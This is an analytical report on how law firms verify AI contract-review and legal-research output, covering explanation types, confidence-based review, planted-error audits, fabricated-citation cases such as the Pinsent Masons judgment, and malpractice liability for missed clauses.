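Contract tools offer several kinds of explanation besides quotations. Suppose clause 14.2 of a supply agreement requires the customer's consent to a change of control. Forty pages later, Schedule 4 replaces consent with notice, and under the agreement the schedule overrides the main terms. The tool wrongly reports that consent is required.

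| Explanation | What a reviewer can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Source span | Whether clause 14.2 says what the tool reports | Schedule 4 |
| Written rationale | Whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given | Any passage the reasons leave out |
| Stated confidence | Nothing in the contract, though it can suggest which answers to read first | The cause of any doubt, and errors made with high confidence |
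| Comparison with a standard clause | Which words in clause 14.2 are unusual or missing | Schedule 4, and whether the difference matters to this client |

A lawyer can use a source span to spot a misquotation in seconds, but in this case the quotation is accurate and the answer is still wrong. If the tool had missed both passages and reported no clause, the lawyer would have no span to check.

A written rationale could reveal the mistake by stating that the tool had considered only the main terms, or it could explain clause 14.2 fluently and make the lawyer more confident in the wrong answer. Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasons do not always reflect how it reached its answer, so a sensible rationale is weak evidence that the tool checked the relevant text.

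Comparing a clause with a standard version helps most when the tool or the contract has left something out. A lawyer who reads a liability cap on its own may not notice that the usual exception for confidentiality is missing. A side-by-side comparison shows the gap. Such comparisons seem useful for the dropped conditions that were common in the CUAD audit, but there appears to be no controlled test of whether they help lawyers catch more errors.

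Interviews with four lawyers in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) suggest what lawyers would want from an explanation. One said they would compare each sentence of an answer with the relevant part of the contract. Another would list the key elements, such as five exceptions, and check that the answer included all five. A third would follow the citations and then check the rest of the contract for anything the answer had missed. Showing the source passage makes it faster to compare sentences, and helps lawyers check the list of exceptions if the passage contains them all, but it does little to help them find omissions elsewhere in the contract.

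In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) separates errors of commission, which appear in the output, from errors of omission, which a reviewer can find only by redoing the work. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, says research on legal AI has measured how often some tools fail but not how likely people are to notice. He doubts that statistical methods can help with a single AI-drafted document, but a firm can sample a review table for omissions.

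Junior lawyers may have the most trouble using any of these explanations. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that lawyers struggle to evaluate AI answers on unfamiliar issues, juniors most of all. Firms often give juniors the first check of a bulk review. A junior can confirm a quotation as well as a partner can, but may not know that supply agreements often put their overriding terms in a schedule.

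### When explanations persuade and when they save work

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers. Their participants were online workers. Some answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), and others judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65%, and people working alone scored 67% in a pilot.

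All assisted participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the LSAT questions, the explanation was a short argument written by one of the researchers, who had to argue for wrong options too because the AI sometimes chose them.

AI help raised accuracy on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly raise it further. Explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. On the LSAT questions and beer reviews, it also made them less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. This happened even though participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they were right. Lawyers checking a review table rarely get such feedback.

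On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw obvious errors and learned to rely on the AI less. In contract review, the same effect would help lawyers catch a wrong governing law more than a missing exception on page 40.

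An argument for an LSAT answer doesn't make the answer much easier to check, because the reader still has to reason through the question. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Vasconcelos and colleagues, argues that people decide whether to check an AI's answer partly by weighing the effort against the benefit. In its experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when participants could earn a larger bonus for correct answers. The experiments did not involve legal work, but the theory fits the different results for LSAT arguments and cited quotations.

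It also predicts that lawyers will look harder for false extractions than for misses. In the running example of 1,000 contracts, a lawyer who takes 30 seconds to open each source span will find a false extraction about every two minutes. Finding each missed clause would take about 164 hours of reading at the pace of the junior lawyers in Onit's comparison.

Highlighting keeps more of the contract in view than a summary, which a reader can check only by going back to the document. In *Building a better lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and Norkute (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting, an AI summary or no AI help. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the time taken by 30% without a measured loss of quality, whereas summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

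Highlighting could still draw attention away from a clause the tool missed. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues found in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (2023) that highlighting did not change the share of time people spent on each section of a legal document, but they saw possible signs that it changed where and when people looked. Neither result shows whether readers overlook more of the unhighlighted text. A test for contract review would need documents in which the tool had failed to highlight an important clause.

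### Reviewing the least confident answers

If a tool gives a confidence score for each answer, lawyers can check only the answers that score below a chosen threshold. The scores are calibrated if they match the tool's accuracy, so that, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right.

Threshold review depends even more on whether wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. A tool that reports 97% confidence in every answer and gets 97% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. If another tool reported 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, a reviewer could find all its errors by checking the lowest scores first, even though the tool would be badly calibrated. Calibration matters when a firm uses the scores to estimate how many errors remain.

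In this invented case, a tool produces 41,000 answers, of which 1,230 (3%) are wrong. Lawyers have time to check 8,200 answers, a fifth of the total. The fifth with the lowest confidence contains 738 of the errors (60%), while a random fifth would contain about 246.

| Answers checked | Errors left if reviewers catch them all | Errors left if reviewers catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,230 | 1,230 |
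| A random fifth | 984 | 1,058 |
| The least confident fifth | 492 | 713 |

If reviewers catch every error in the answers they check, 492 errors remain in the unchecked answers. If they catch 70%, another 221 remain in the checked answers, and these may be more dangerous because the table marks them as verified.

The firm could check more answers or check the same ones more carefully. Suppose the next fifth of answers contained another 20% of the errors, or 246. Reviewers who caught 70% of these would remove 172 errors but would have to read 8,200 more answers. Catching every error in the first fifth would remove another 221 without adding any answers to read, though each might take longer. Having a second person read the lowest-confidence answers could therefore be more useful than checking a larger share of the answers.

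These figures assume that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. The students in the court-file experiment overturned at least about 3% of correct recommendations. At a 3% rate, reviewers of the least confident fifth would make about 224 of its 7,462 correct answers wrong, raising total errors from 713 to 937. Reviewers of the random fifth would add 239 errors while removing 172, leaving the table with more errors than if nobody had checked it.

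If reviewers catch 70% of wrong answers and overturn 3% of right ones, review reduces errors only when more than about 4% of the answers checked are wrong. In the least confident fifth of answers, 9% are wrong, compared with 1.5% of the rest, so review would reduce errors only in that fifth. Contract lawyers may overturn fewer correct answers than students did, especially when they can see the contract wording. A firm could also require a second lawyer to approve any change to the tool's answer, which would take little time because there would be few changes.

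Bansal and colleagues' experiment offers some support for sorting by confidence. In each of the two review tasks, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the half of its answers with the lowest confidence. But each task had only 50 short texts, and the AI was a trained classifier with recalibrated confidence scores. The confidence an LLM states in words or numbers may be a less reliable guide to its errors.

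John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*. The rate of wrong answers given with high confidence was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules that an amendment had replaced, and its average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. Lawyers who checked only the answers with low stated confidence would miss such errors. The questions were about law rather than the text of a contract, so the rates do not carry over to clause extraction, but a contract tool that overlooks an amendment could fail in the same way.

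A model may also miss a clause with high confidence, because if it never received the clause, nothing in its input would lower its score. A firm that uses a threshold should therefore also check a random sample of the confident answers. In the example, a sample of 200 from the 32,800 would contain three errors on average, and many more errors than that would be a sign that the scores were not working.

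### Staying alert when errors are rare

Reviewers have less reason to stay alert when a tool makes fewer errors. About one in 11 answers is wrong in the fifth with the lowest confidence. Only one in 67 of the rest is wrong, so a lawyer reading those at one a minute would go more than an hour between errors on average. Someone who has just confirmed 60 correct answers will naturally expect the next one to be correct.

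People may review documents differently in an experiment than at work. Worledge and colleagues report that the Los Angeles court rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. In the experiment, students without AI rejected eight of 11 such cases. The court's staff may have missed defects because they expected few, but they also spent about four minutes per case and had no standard checklist of the requirements. The students knew they were looking for defects, so catch rates from such experiments are probably higher than a lawyer would achieve several days into a contract review.

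Planted errors would let a firm measure its own reviewers. Before the review, someone changes a number of answers that the firm knows to be right and keeps a list of the changes. Suppose the firm plants 100 errors among the 8,200 answers and the reviewers catch 70. The catch rate is then about 70%, though chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 60% to 78%. If the reviewers also found 517 genuine errors, the firm can estimate how many there were:

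517 ÷ 0.70 = 739

About 222 real errors would remain among the checked answers. Without the planted errors, the firm would know only that its lawyers had found 517.

The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble genuine ones. An obvious error, such as a date changed from 2027 to 2072, would make reviewers look better than they are. A fair test would drop exceptions from summaries, cite superseded clauses and replace some correct extractions with "not present". The firm must then correct every planted error, including the 30 that nobody caught, before the client receives the table.

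There seems to be no published trial of planted errors in legal review, so their effect on lawyers' alertness is uncertain. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. Finding errors may have made the students more careful, and planted errors would give lawyers that experience safely. But the pattern could also arise because students who check more find more fabrications. The effect of bonuses in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments suggests that rewarding reviewers for catching planted errors might help.

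Another remedy is to have reviewers answer before they see the tool's answer. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a person's judgement. They cite a sentencing experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced decisions at least as much as precedent did. A reviewer who has already written that a clause requires only notice has a reason to investigate if the tool's answer is that it requires consent.

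In the court-file experiment, students working alone were right 88% of the time, the tool 93%, and students who saw the tool's recommendation from the start 94%. If the errors of the tool and the students working alone were independent, both would be wrong on less than 1% of these yes-or-no questions, and they would disagree on about 17%. A third reader who settled those disagreements correctly could bring accuracy to 99%. The real gain would be smaller, because a confusing document tends to mislead both people and software. The firm would also have to pay for a full manual review as well as the third reader.

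Trials have not shown that answering before seeing an AI's suggestions protects people from bad ones. In a 2026 trial described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 law students wrote a legal memo without AI and then revised it with AI. Weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that the students had only 20 minutes to revise. They were also rewriting an argument rather than checking facts against a document, so the result only suggests that people who have worked out a good answer may still abandon it.

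The same trial gives a reason not to hide AI output in every case. Students who had used AI to summarise the law later wrote better memos without AI than students who had not used it. Good AI work can evidently help people understand a problem. A firm might therefore show lawyers the tool's answers for most columns, but have them give their own answer first in the sample of contracts where the tool reports no change-of-control clause. The lawyers have to read those contracts anyway, so hiding the tool's answer until then adds almost no time.

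## Fabricated citations in court and unseen errors in contracts

The students in these experiments knew someone would count their mistakes. The best public evidence of how checking fails in practising lawyers' ordinary work comes from litigation, where lawyers have filed documents citing cases or rules that an AI system invented.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When their opponent and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and filed purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

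### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has collected such decisions from around the world since April 2025. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His database held 1,598 cases on 9 June 2026 (Goodman, Law Society Gazette) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

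Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. If an opponent spots a fake case and the lawyer quietly withdraws it, there may be no decision to include.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected incidents, which reached 100 entries in October. Lawyers or law firms were involved in 18% of them (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination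 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Charlotin thinks there are relatively few cases. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports one documented hallucination per 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023. But lawyers probably used no AI in many of those cases, and Clio acknowledges that its figure covers only the errors someone caught. Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings contains invented material.

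The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI. Some of the fall may only reflect delays in adding cases, because at least 33 of the 150 cases added to the database between 10 October and 23 November must date from before October.

The errors are also becoming harder to spot. A US appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. The cases cited were real, and the errors could pass for ordinary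 legal writing.

### Research tools made for lawyers

Vendors have tried to prevent invented citations by having the model answer from a database of real legal sources. A 2024 Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues found that leading research tools of this kind still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Critics of the ABA's opinion cited these figures.

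The products have changed since then, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The later trial in which law students used Vincent AI counted only the hallucinations left in the students' finished work, so it cannot show how much the tools themselves have improved.

Lawyers still get into trouble with products made for legal work. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers. A policy that bans only ChatGPT would not have prevented the errors made with these legal products.

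### Two letters from Pinsent Masons

The judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) records in unusual detail how an invented rule got past three lawyers at Pinsent Masons, a large firm. The judge had 59 pages of chat between a junior associate and an AI tool that the firm was piloting.

An insolvency practitioner was changing firms, and Pinsent Masons made a routine application to a London court to appoint replacements for him on a small number of companies. The draft order also released him from liability for his past work. On 20 March, the court asked what power it had to grant that release for companies in liquidation.

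The junior associate asked the AI tool, which cited rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules and supplied a paragraph expressly giving courts this power. The real rule concerns who may apply when one of the people being replaced is an administrator. The tool's output had included a warning that its wording might be inexact and advice to check the government's legislation website. The associate emailed the paragraph to a senior associate without mentioning AI, and later used the tool to draft a letter to the court.

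| Who saw the invented rule | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Junior associate | The text came from AI, and the tool repeatedly advised checking it | Apparently never looked up the rule |
| Partner | Did not know about the AI | Replied that the letter looked "good to go" |
| Senior associate | Did not know about the AI, but had once searched the Insolvency Act for such a power and found none | Gave the letter a cursory review because the partner had approved it |
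| Judge | Knew this part of the rules and had never seen such a power | Looked up the rule |

After both supervisors approved the letter on 30 March, the junior associate asked the tool again where the quotation came from. The tool replied that it could not verify the wording and that unverified text should not appear as a quotation. The associate removed the quotation marks but kept the introductory words "which provides as follows", and sent the letter nine minutes after the tool's last warning.

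The judge searched the rules for the quoted phrases, found none of them and asked for an explanation. When the junior associate gave the tool the full text of the real rule, its output stated that the quoted wording did not exist and that the honest response was to admit this. But the senior associate assumed that the junior had done proper research and asked for a letter explaining that the passage was a summary. The junior pasted her instructions into the tool, which produced a letter to the court stating that the passage "was not intended as a direct quotation". The senior associate approved it without consulting the partner.

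The firm warned staff in its AI policy that output could be "entirely fabricated" and told them to check all of it for accuracy. It also required an appropriately qualified person to check AI-assisted client work "in the usual way". This second check was weak because supervisors don't usually look up a quotation from legislation when a qualified colleague supplies it. Judge Mullen accepted that the two supervisors might have expected the quotation to come from an authoritative source, but held that they should have checked it anyway. The senior associate said she had not known then that AI tools could hallucinate.

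Pinsent Masons referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs and began reviewing its safeguards. In its judgment of 22 May, the court publicly admonished the firm and the two supervisors and left the investigation to the regulator. The judge made no final findings of fact and considered contempt proceedings against the junior associate disproportionate. He wrote that he might have taken no further action if the firm had given the true explanation and an apology when first asked.

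Any of the three lawyers could have looked up the rule in a few minutes, but none did, so lack of time does not explain this failure well. Each supervisor had some reason to think that someone else had looked it up. A partner who receives a finished due diligence table is in a similar position, except that the table may contain 30,000 answers.

### Who would notice a missed clause

The judge pointed out that the court was especially at risk of being misled because nobody opposed the application. He caught the error because the answer surprised him. In a contested case, the other side's lawyers have a reason to look up every authority. In a small claims case about the return of goods, opposing counsel found that a firm had cited real cases with the wrong references and for propositions they did not support.

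An AI error in a deal may never be discovered. Suppose a tool reports that a supply agreement has no restriction on assignment, when the agreement forbids the buyer to transfer it without consent. If the buyer never transfers the agreement, nobody discovers the mistake. If the buyer transfers it three years later, the supplier may not object, or may privately use the breach to negotiate a higher price. The public would learn of the AI error only if the dispute led to a published judgment that explained how the buyer's lawyers had missed the clause.

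Two people who work for legal software suppliers make this argument in Goodman's article. David Howorth of Avvoka contrasts a fake citation, which is "findable eventually", with a plausible clause that is wrong for the deal. Alex Smith of iManage expects courtroom errors to come to light because litigation is adversarial, but contract errors to stay hidden until something goes wrong. Both argue from how contracts work, not from documented failures, and their companies may benefit from such worries.

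Charlotin's database can't fill that gap. Contract disputes are the largest category among its American entries involving lawyers, with 135, but these entries concern what lawyers filed in court. His rules would exclude a judgment about a missed clause, because a missed clause is not invented material. Client confidentiality also keeps most contract work out of public view.

An absence of published judgments about clauses missed by AI tools would prove little about how often the tools miss them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of missed clauses ever matter, 20% of those cause a dispute, 10% of the disputes end in a published judgment, and a quarter of those judgments mention the AI tool. Only one missed clause in 4,000 would then lead to a published judgment that mentions the tool.

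| | If tools missed 2,000 clauses | If tools missed 200 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses that matter later | 100 | 10 |
| Disputes | 20 | 2 |
| Published judgments | 2 | 0.2 |
| Judgments that mention the AI tool | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance of no such judgment | 61% | 95% |

In both columns, the likely result is no known failures, even though the tools make ten times as many errors in one as in the other. The true chance of an empty record is even higher, because disputes take years to reach judgment and firms have only recently begun using LLMs for bulk review. Claims against law firms could reveal some errors sooner, but many of those claims may also settle privately.

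### The contract is in the file

A good reply to this argument is that a contract reviewer already has the document that contains the answer, and a current tool usually cites the passage. A firm that doubts the tool's results can reread a sample before the deal closes or years afterwards. A legal researcher has no fixed set of documents to check, because the most relevant case could be anywhere in the law reports.

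Hicks matches four kinds of mistake in AI-written briefs with the checks that catch them. Most have a close counterpart in contract review:

| Mistake in a brief | What catches it | Similar mistake in contract review | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A citation lookup | The clause does not exist | Opening the source span |
| The case does not support the point | Reading the case carefully | The summary misstates the clause | Reading the whole clause |
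| Another court has overturned the case | A citator, which tracks later decisions | An amendment has replaced the clause | Searching for amendments |
| The brief drops a strong argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | The table omits a clause | Reading the contract |

The reply is strongest for the mistakes in the top two rows, where a lawyer can check an answer quickly by reading a passage. It is much weaker for the omitted clause, because the lawyer has no passage to check.

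People may also fail to open a source even when it is easy to find. The Insolvency Rules are free online, and the AI tool named the website. A firm can therefore detect contract review errors more easily than their absence from public records suggests, but only if it deliberately looks for them.

### Policies, training and signatures

Law firms have mostly responded to the court cases with policies, training and sign-offs. *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (Legal Futures, 2026), by Patrick Herald of the vendor Access Legal, argues that these measures can make it look as if firms have changed when they haven't. Herald dislikes the word "hallucination" because it suggests an occasional glitch in a system that can tell right answers from wrong ones. He argues that language models can't do this, and that lawyers who don't understand that won't recognise the models' mistakes.

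His main example is the small claims case. A paralegal used AI for research, a consultant solicitor signed a statement of truth without checking the documents it covered, and a director filed a legal argument that she said she had not reviewed. Before the judgment, the director assured the court that the firm had tightened its procedures, and attached a certificate, dated two days earlier, from an online AI course. The statement of truth on that assurance used outdated wording. The judge referred two solicitors to the regulator.

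The example supports Herald's complaint about certificates, but his broader evidence is weaker. He notes that cases multiplied after the regulator warned about AI in 2023. AI use also grew rapidly in those years, so cases might have increased even if the warning had made individual lawyers more careful.

Many firms have not yet tried the usual response of training staff and enforcing a written AI policy. In a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a legal software company, 69% used general-purpose AI tools at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Yet 54% of firms had no structured AI training, and only 9% had a written policy that they actively enforced. Heidrick (2026) reports these figures in *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It*, an article that 8am sponsored.

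Training does not always prevent errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, much as the junior associate at Pinsent Masons had done. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

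Filings that a policy helped to correct never reach a database, so these failures do not prove that policies are useless. They do suggest which rules are likely to help. Michael Kennedy of Addleshaw Goddard told Goodman that anyone at the firm who passes on AI-assisted work must say that they used AI, confirm that they checked the output and be able to provide the sources. If the junior associate at Pinsent Masons had followed such a rule, the supervisors would at least have known to look up the quotation. Addleshaw Goddard has also set up AGPT to answer legal questions by directing the user to the firm's research page, a safeguard that does not depend on a hurried lawyer remembering the policy.

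Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes documents that licensed lawyers signed although the analysis was not their own, and notes that this is much harder to prove than a fake case. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a lawyer did the analysis, and so is a tick beside a row in a contract review table.

### When there is no time to check everything

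Lawyers in court are supposed to verify every piece of information they submit, a speaker at the ABA's technology conference said, according to ABA Journal. That is realistic for a brief with 30 citations, which would take three hours to look up at six minutes each. A lawyer who skips this work risks a public reprimand.

For contracts, the same rule can require work that nobody has agreed to pay for. Suppose the client's fee covers 100 hours of checking in the running example of 1,000 contracts. Reading them all at the pace of the junior lawyers in Onit's comparison would take 933 hours. If the firm orders its staff to check everything in 100 hours, they have six minutes per contract, which may be long enough to search for a phrase but not to read a supply agreement and its schedules. They will have to skim or leave contracts unopened, and the partner will probably still receive a table marked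 as verified.

The firm could instead spend about one hour opening the source spans for the 122 clauses the tool reported, and the other 99 hours reading about 106 of the 878 contracts where it reported none. Even if the lawyers found no missed clauses in that sample, as many as about 25 could remain in the 878 contracts, as in the elusion test on the same contracts, and the lawyers would have to tell the client so. Some clients would then pay for more reading. Under a rule to check everything, they would not have learned of the shortfall and could not have made that choice.

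No trial seems to have compared the two kinds of instruction in a law firm, so their effect on lawyers' behaviour is uncertain. But a supervisor can tell whether someone has read 106 named contracts by asking for the notes on each, while an order to check everything leaves no comparable record. The narrower instruction would also have suited Pinsent Masons. A rule that someone other than the drafter must open the source of every quotation would have taken a few minutes to follow.

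## Malpractice claims and insurance: who pays for a missed clause

If a client discovers after a deal that its lawyers missed a clause, it may sue them for negligence, which Americans usually call malpractice. The client has to prove that the lawyers owed it a duty of care, that their work fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused it harm. It also has to prove how much it lost.

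The fullest account of how these rules apply to AI comes from England, where the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a Legal Statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. The taskforce concluded that existing law can resolve most disputes. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the statement is not binding, but English judges have directly adopted the taskforce's earlier statements, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*.

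### A buyer loses its largest customer

In the running example, the tool missed five of the 100 change-of-control clauses in 1,000 contracts. Suppose one of the five is in the target company's agreement with its largest customer. The buyer pays $50 million for the company, and three months later the customer uses the clause to leave. The buyer says the company was worth only $42 million without that customer, and sues its law firm for the difference.

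The firm owed its client a duty of care, but the engagement letter determines what that duty covered. If the firm had agreed to review only supplier agreements, the duty probably would not cover a clause in a customer agreement. If the firm had promised to review "all material contracts" and did not mention AI, the buyer could fairly say it expected a lawyer to read the largest one.

Lawyers must use reasonable skill and care, so a missed clause does not prove negligence. According to Legal Futures, the taskforce expects professionals to make sure an AI system has had "sufficient testing" for the task, and thinks those who fail to oversee its output are likely to be negligent. The firm's own records would be the main evidence of its care. Suppose it had tested the tool on earlier deals, then read a random 106 of the 878 contracts where the tool reported no clause, and found no misses. That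 would be good evidence of care, even though five misses remained in the unread contracts.

The same records would show that nobody had opened the agreement with the largest customer. A competent deal lawyer would probably have read it whatever the tool reported, and the buyer's expert witness would focus on that. The buyer could also use test results to prove that the firm knew of the risk, if they showed that the tool found only 83% of change-of-control clauses, as in Addleshaw Goddard's test, and a partner still accepted every "not found". A firm that kept no records would avoid that problem but would have little evidence that it took care.

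The buyer must then prove that better work would have found the clause. If the firm had checked nothing, it could argue that even a proper random sample of 106 contracts would have had only a 12% chance of including this one. The sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the five misses, which might have led to a wider search. Both figures are below 50%, and a claimant must still prove causation on the balance of probabilities, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms for medical claims. The buyer has a much better case if it can show that the firm should have read all the largest contracts, because a lawyer who read this one would probably have seen the clause.

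### What the buyer would have done

The buyer also has to show that it would have acted differently if it had known about the clause. It could have abandoned the purchase, asked the customer for consent or asked the seller for a lower price. After losing the customer, any buyer will say it would have done one of these, so a court will look for evidence from before the sale. An email urging everyone to close by the end of the year would hurt the buyer's case.

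The buyer's response to the 95 clauses the tool found may be the best evidence of what it would have done about the missed clause. If it asked every important customer for consent, it would probably have asked this customer too. If it completed the purchase without contacting any of them, the firm can argue that finding the missed clause would have made no difference.

A lower price would also have required the seller's agreement. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons*, a 1995 case about legal advice on an acquisition, the English Court of Appeal held that a client must prove it would probably have tried to renegotiate, but needs to show only a substantial chance that the other side would have agreed. The court then scales the damages to that chance. California has a stricter rule under *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), which requires the client to prove that it would more likely than not have obtained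 a better result.

Suppose the buyer would have asked for $5 million off the price:

| Chance that the seller would have agreed | Damages in England | Damages in California |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2 million | None |
| 60% | $3 million | $5 million |

The buyer could claim the full $8 million only by proving that it would have abandoned the deal. The firm would also look for reasons the loss was smaller. If the customer could have left on six months' notice for any reason, the buyer might have lost it anyway. If the seller promised in the purchase agreement that no customer could leave because of the sale, the buyer may be able to recover money from the seller, which would reduce its loss. Mills & Reeve notes that a client's own carelessness should still reduce its damages in AI cases. That could apply here if the buyer's managers knew that the customer was unhappy and did not tell their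 lawyers.

### Professional discipline is separate

A regulator can discipline a lawyer whose client has lost nothing. A solicitor who uploads confidential contracts to an insecure tool may face disciplinary proceedings even if nobody else sees the contracts, but the client would have no financial loss to claim in negligence. Courts have also sanctioned lawyers for invented citations whether or not the client's case suffered. Conversely, a single careless oversight in a review can cost a client millions without amounting to misconduct.

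Under the introductory notes to the ABA's Model Rules, breaking a conduct rule should not by itself give a client a claim, but it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the standard of care. The taskforce takes a similar approach to whether a professional should have used AI, which it says depends on any guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence about what competent practitioners do. The buyer could therefore cite the ethics duty to verify AI output as evidence, but would still have to prove causation and loss.

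### Agreeing on the scope in advance

Lawyers limited the scope of due diligence long before they used AI. They commonly read only contracts worth more than an agreed amount each year. For large sets of similar documents, such as leases on a standard form, they may agree to read only a sample. The due diligence report also identifies who may rely on it, usually the buyer and sometimes its lenders. Anyone else who receives a copy normally has to accept that the firm owes them no duty.

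With AI, there is a third category between contracts that lawyers read and contracts that nobody reads. How the engagement letter treats it could decide the buyer's claim:

| What the letter provides | Consequence for the buyer's claim |
|---|---|
| Lawyers will review all material contracts, with no mention of AI | The buyer can argue that a lawyer should have read the customer agreement |
| Lawyers will read contracts worth over $1 million a year. The tool will review the rest, and lawyers will check a random 106 of those where it reports no clause | The claim is strong if the missed clause is in a contract above the threshold, and much weaker if it is in one below |
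| Lawyers will read contracts worth over $1 million a year, and nobody will review the rest | The firm has no duty to find clauses in small contracts, but the buyer may ask why it did not suggest using a tool |

A threshold works only if someone knows what each contract is worth. In Onit's test, annual contract value was among the fields that models extracted worst. A firm that lets the tool sort contracts by value could therefore leave the largest one unread by any lawyer. Taking the figures from the target's sales records is safer.

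The letter should also explain what "no clause found" means. If the firm puts lawyer-checked and unchecked answers in the same table, the buyer will reasonably rely on both. The firm could put the unchecked answers in a separate schedule, with the sample result and the number of misses that might remain. It could also try to disclaim all responsibility for that schedule, but English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion, and a client who paid for the schedule would have a good argument that this one was unreasonable.

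English firms commonly agree on a liability cap with business clients, but American firms have less freedom to limit what they would pay. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer cannot limit malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent legal advice on that agreement, although the lawyer and client can agree to narrow the scope of the work.

Insurers and brokers also have reasons to want these terms in writing. Marsh's *2026 Solicitors Proposal Form*, which English firms complete to apply for cover through the broker, includes questions about whether the firm systematically records the scope of its work and updates its terms when instructions change. Such a change could be 300 extra contracts arriving in a deal's data room a week before signing. Sean Burke, a US broker quoted in Independent Agent's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, calls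 client sign-off on AI use "a great protection against a future claim".

### What insurers report about claims

If the buyer wins, the firm's liability insurer normally pays, after the firm has paid its deductible. Insurers therefore know about claims that settle privately and never appear in court records. In May 2026 EPIC, an insurance broker, published its annual survey of 13 leading insurers, which cover more than 80% of the 200 highest-earning US law firms. Seven had seen an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. Eileen Garczynski, the survey's author, explains in Snape's *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (2026) that insurers in earlier surveys had worried about AI but were not seeing claims.

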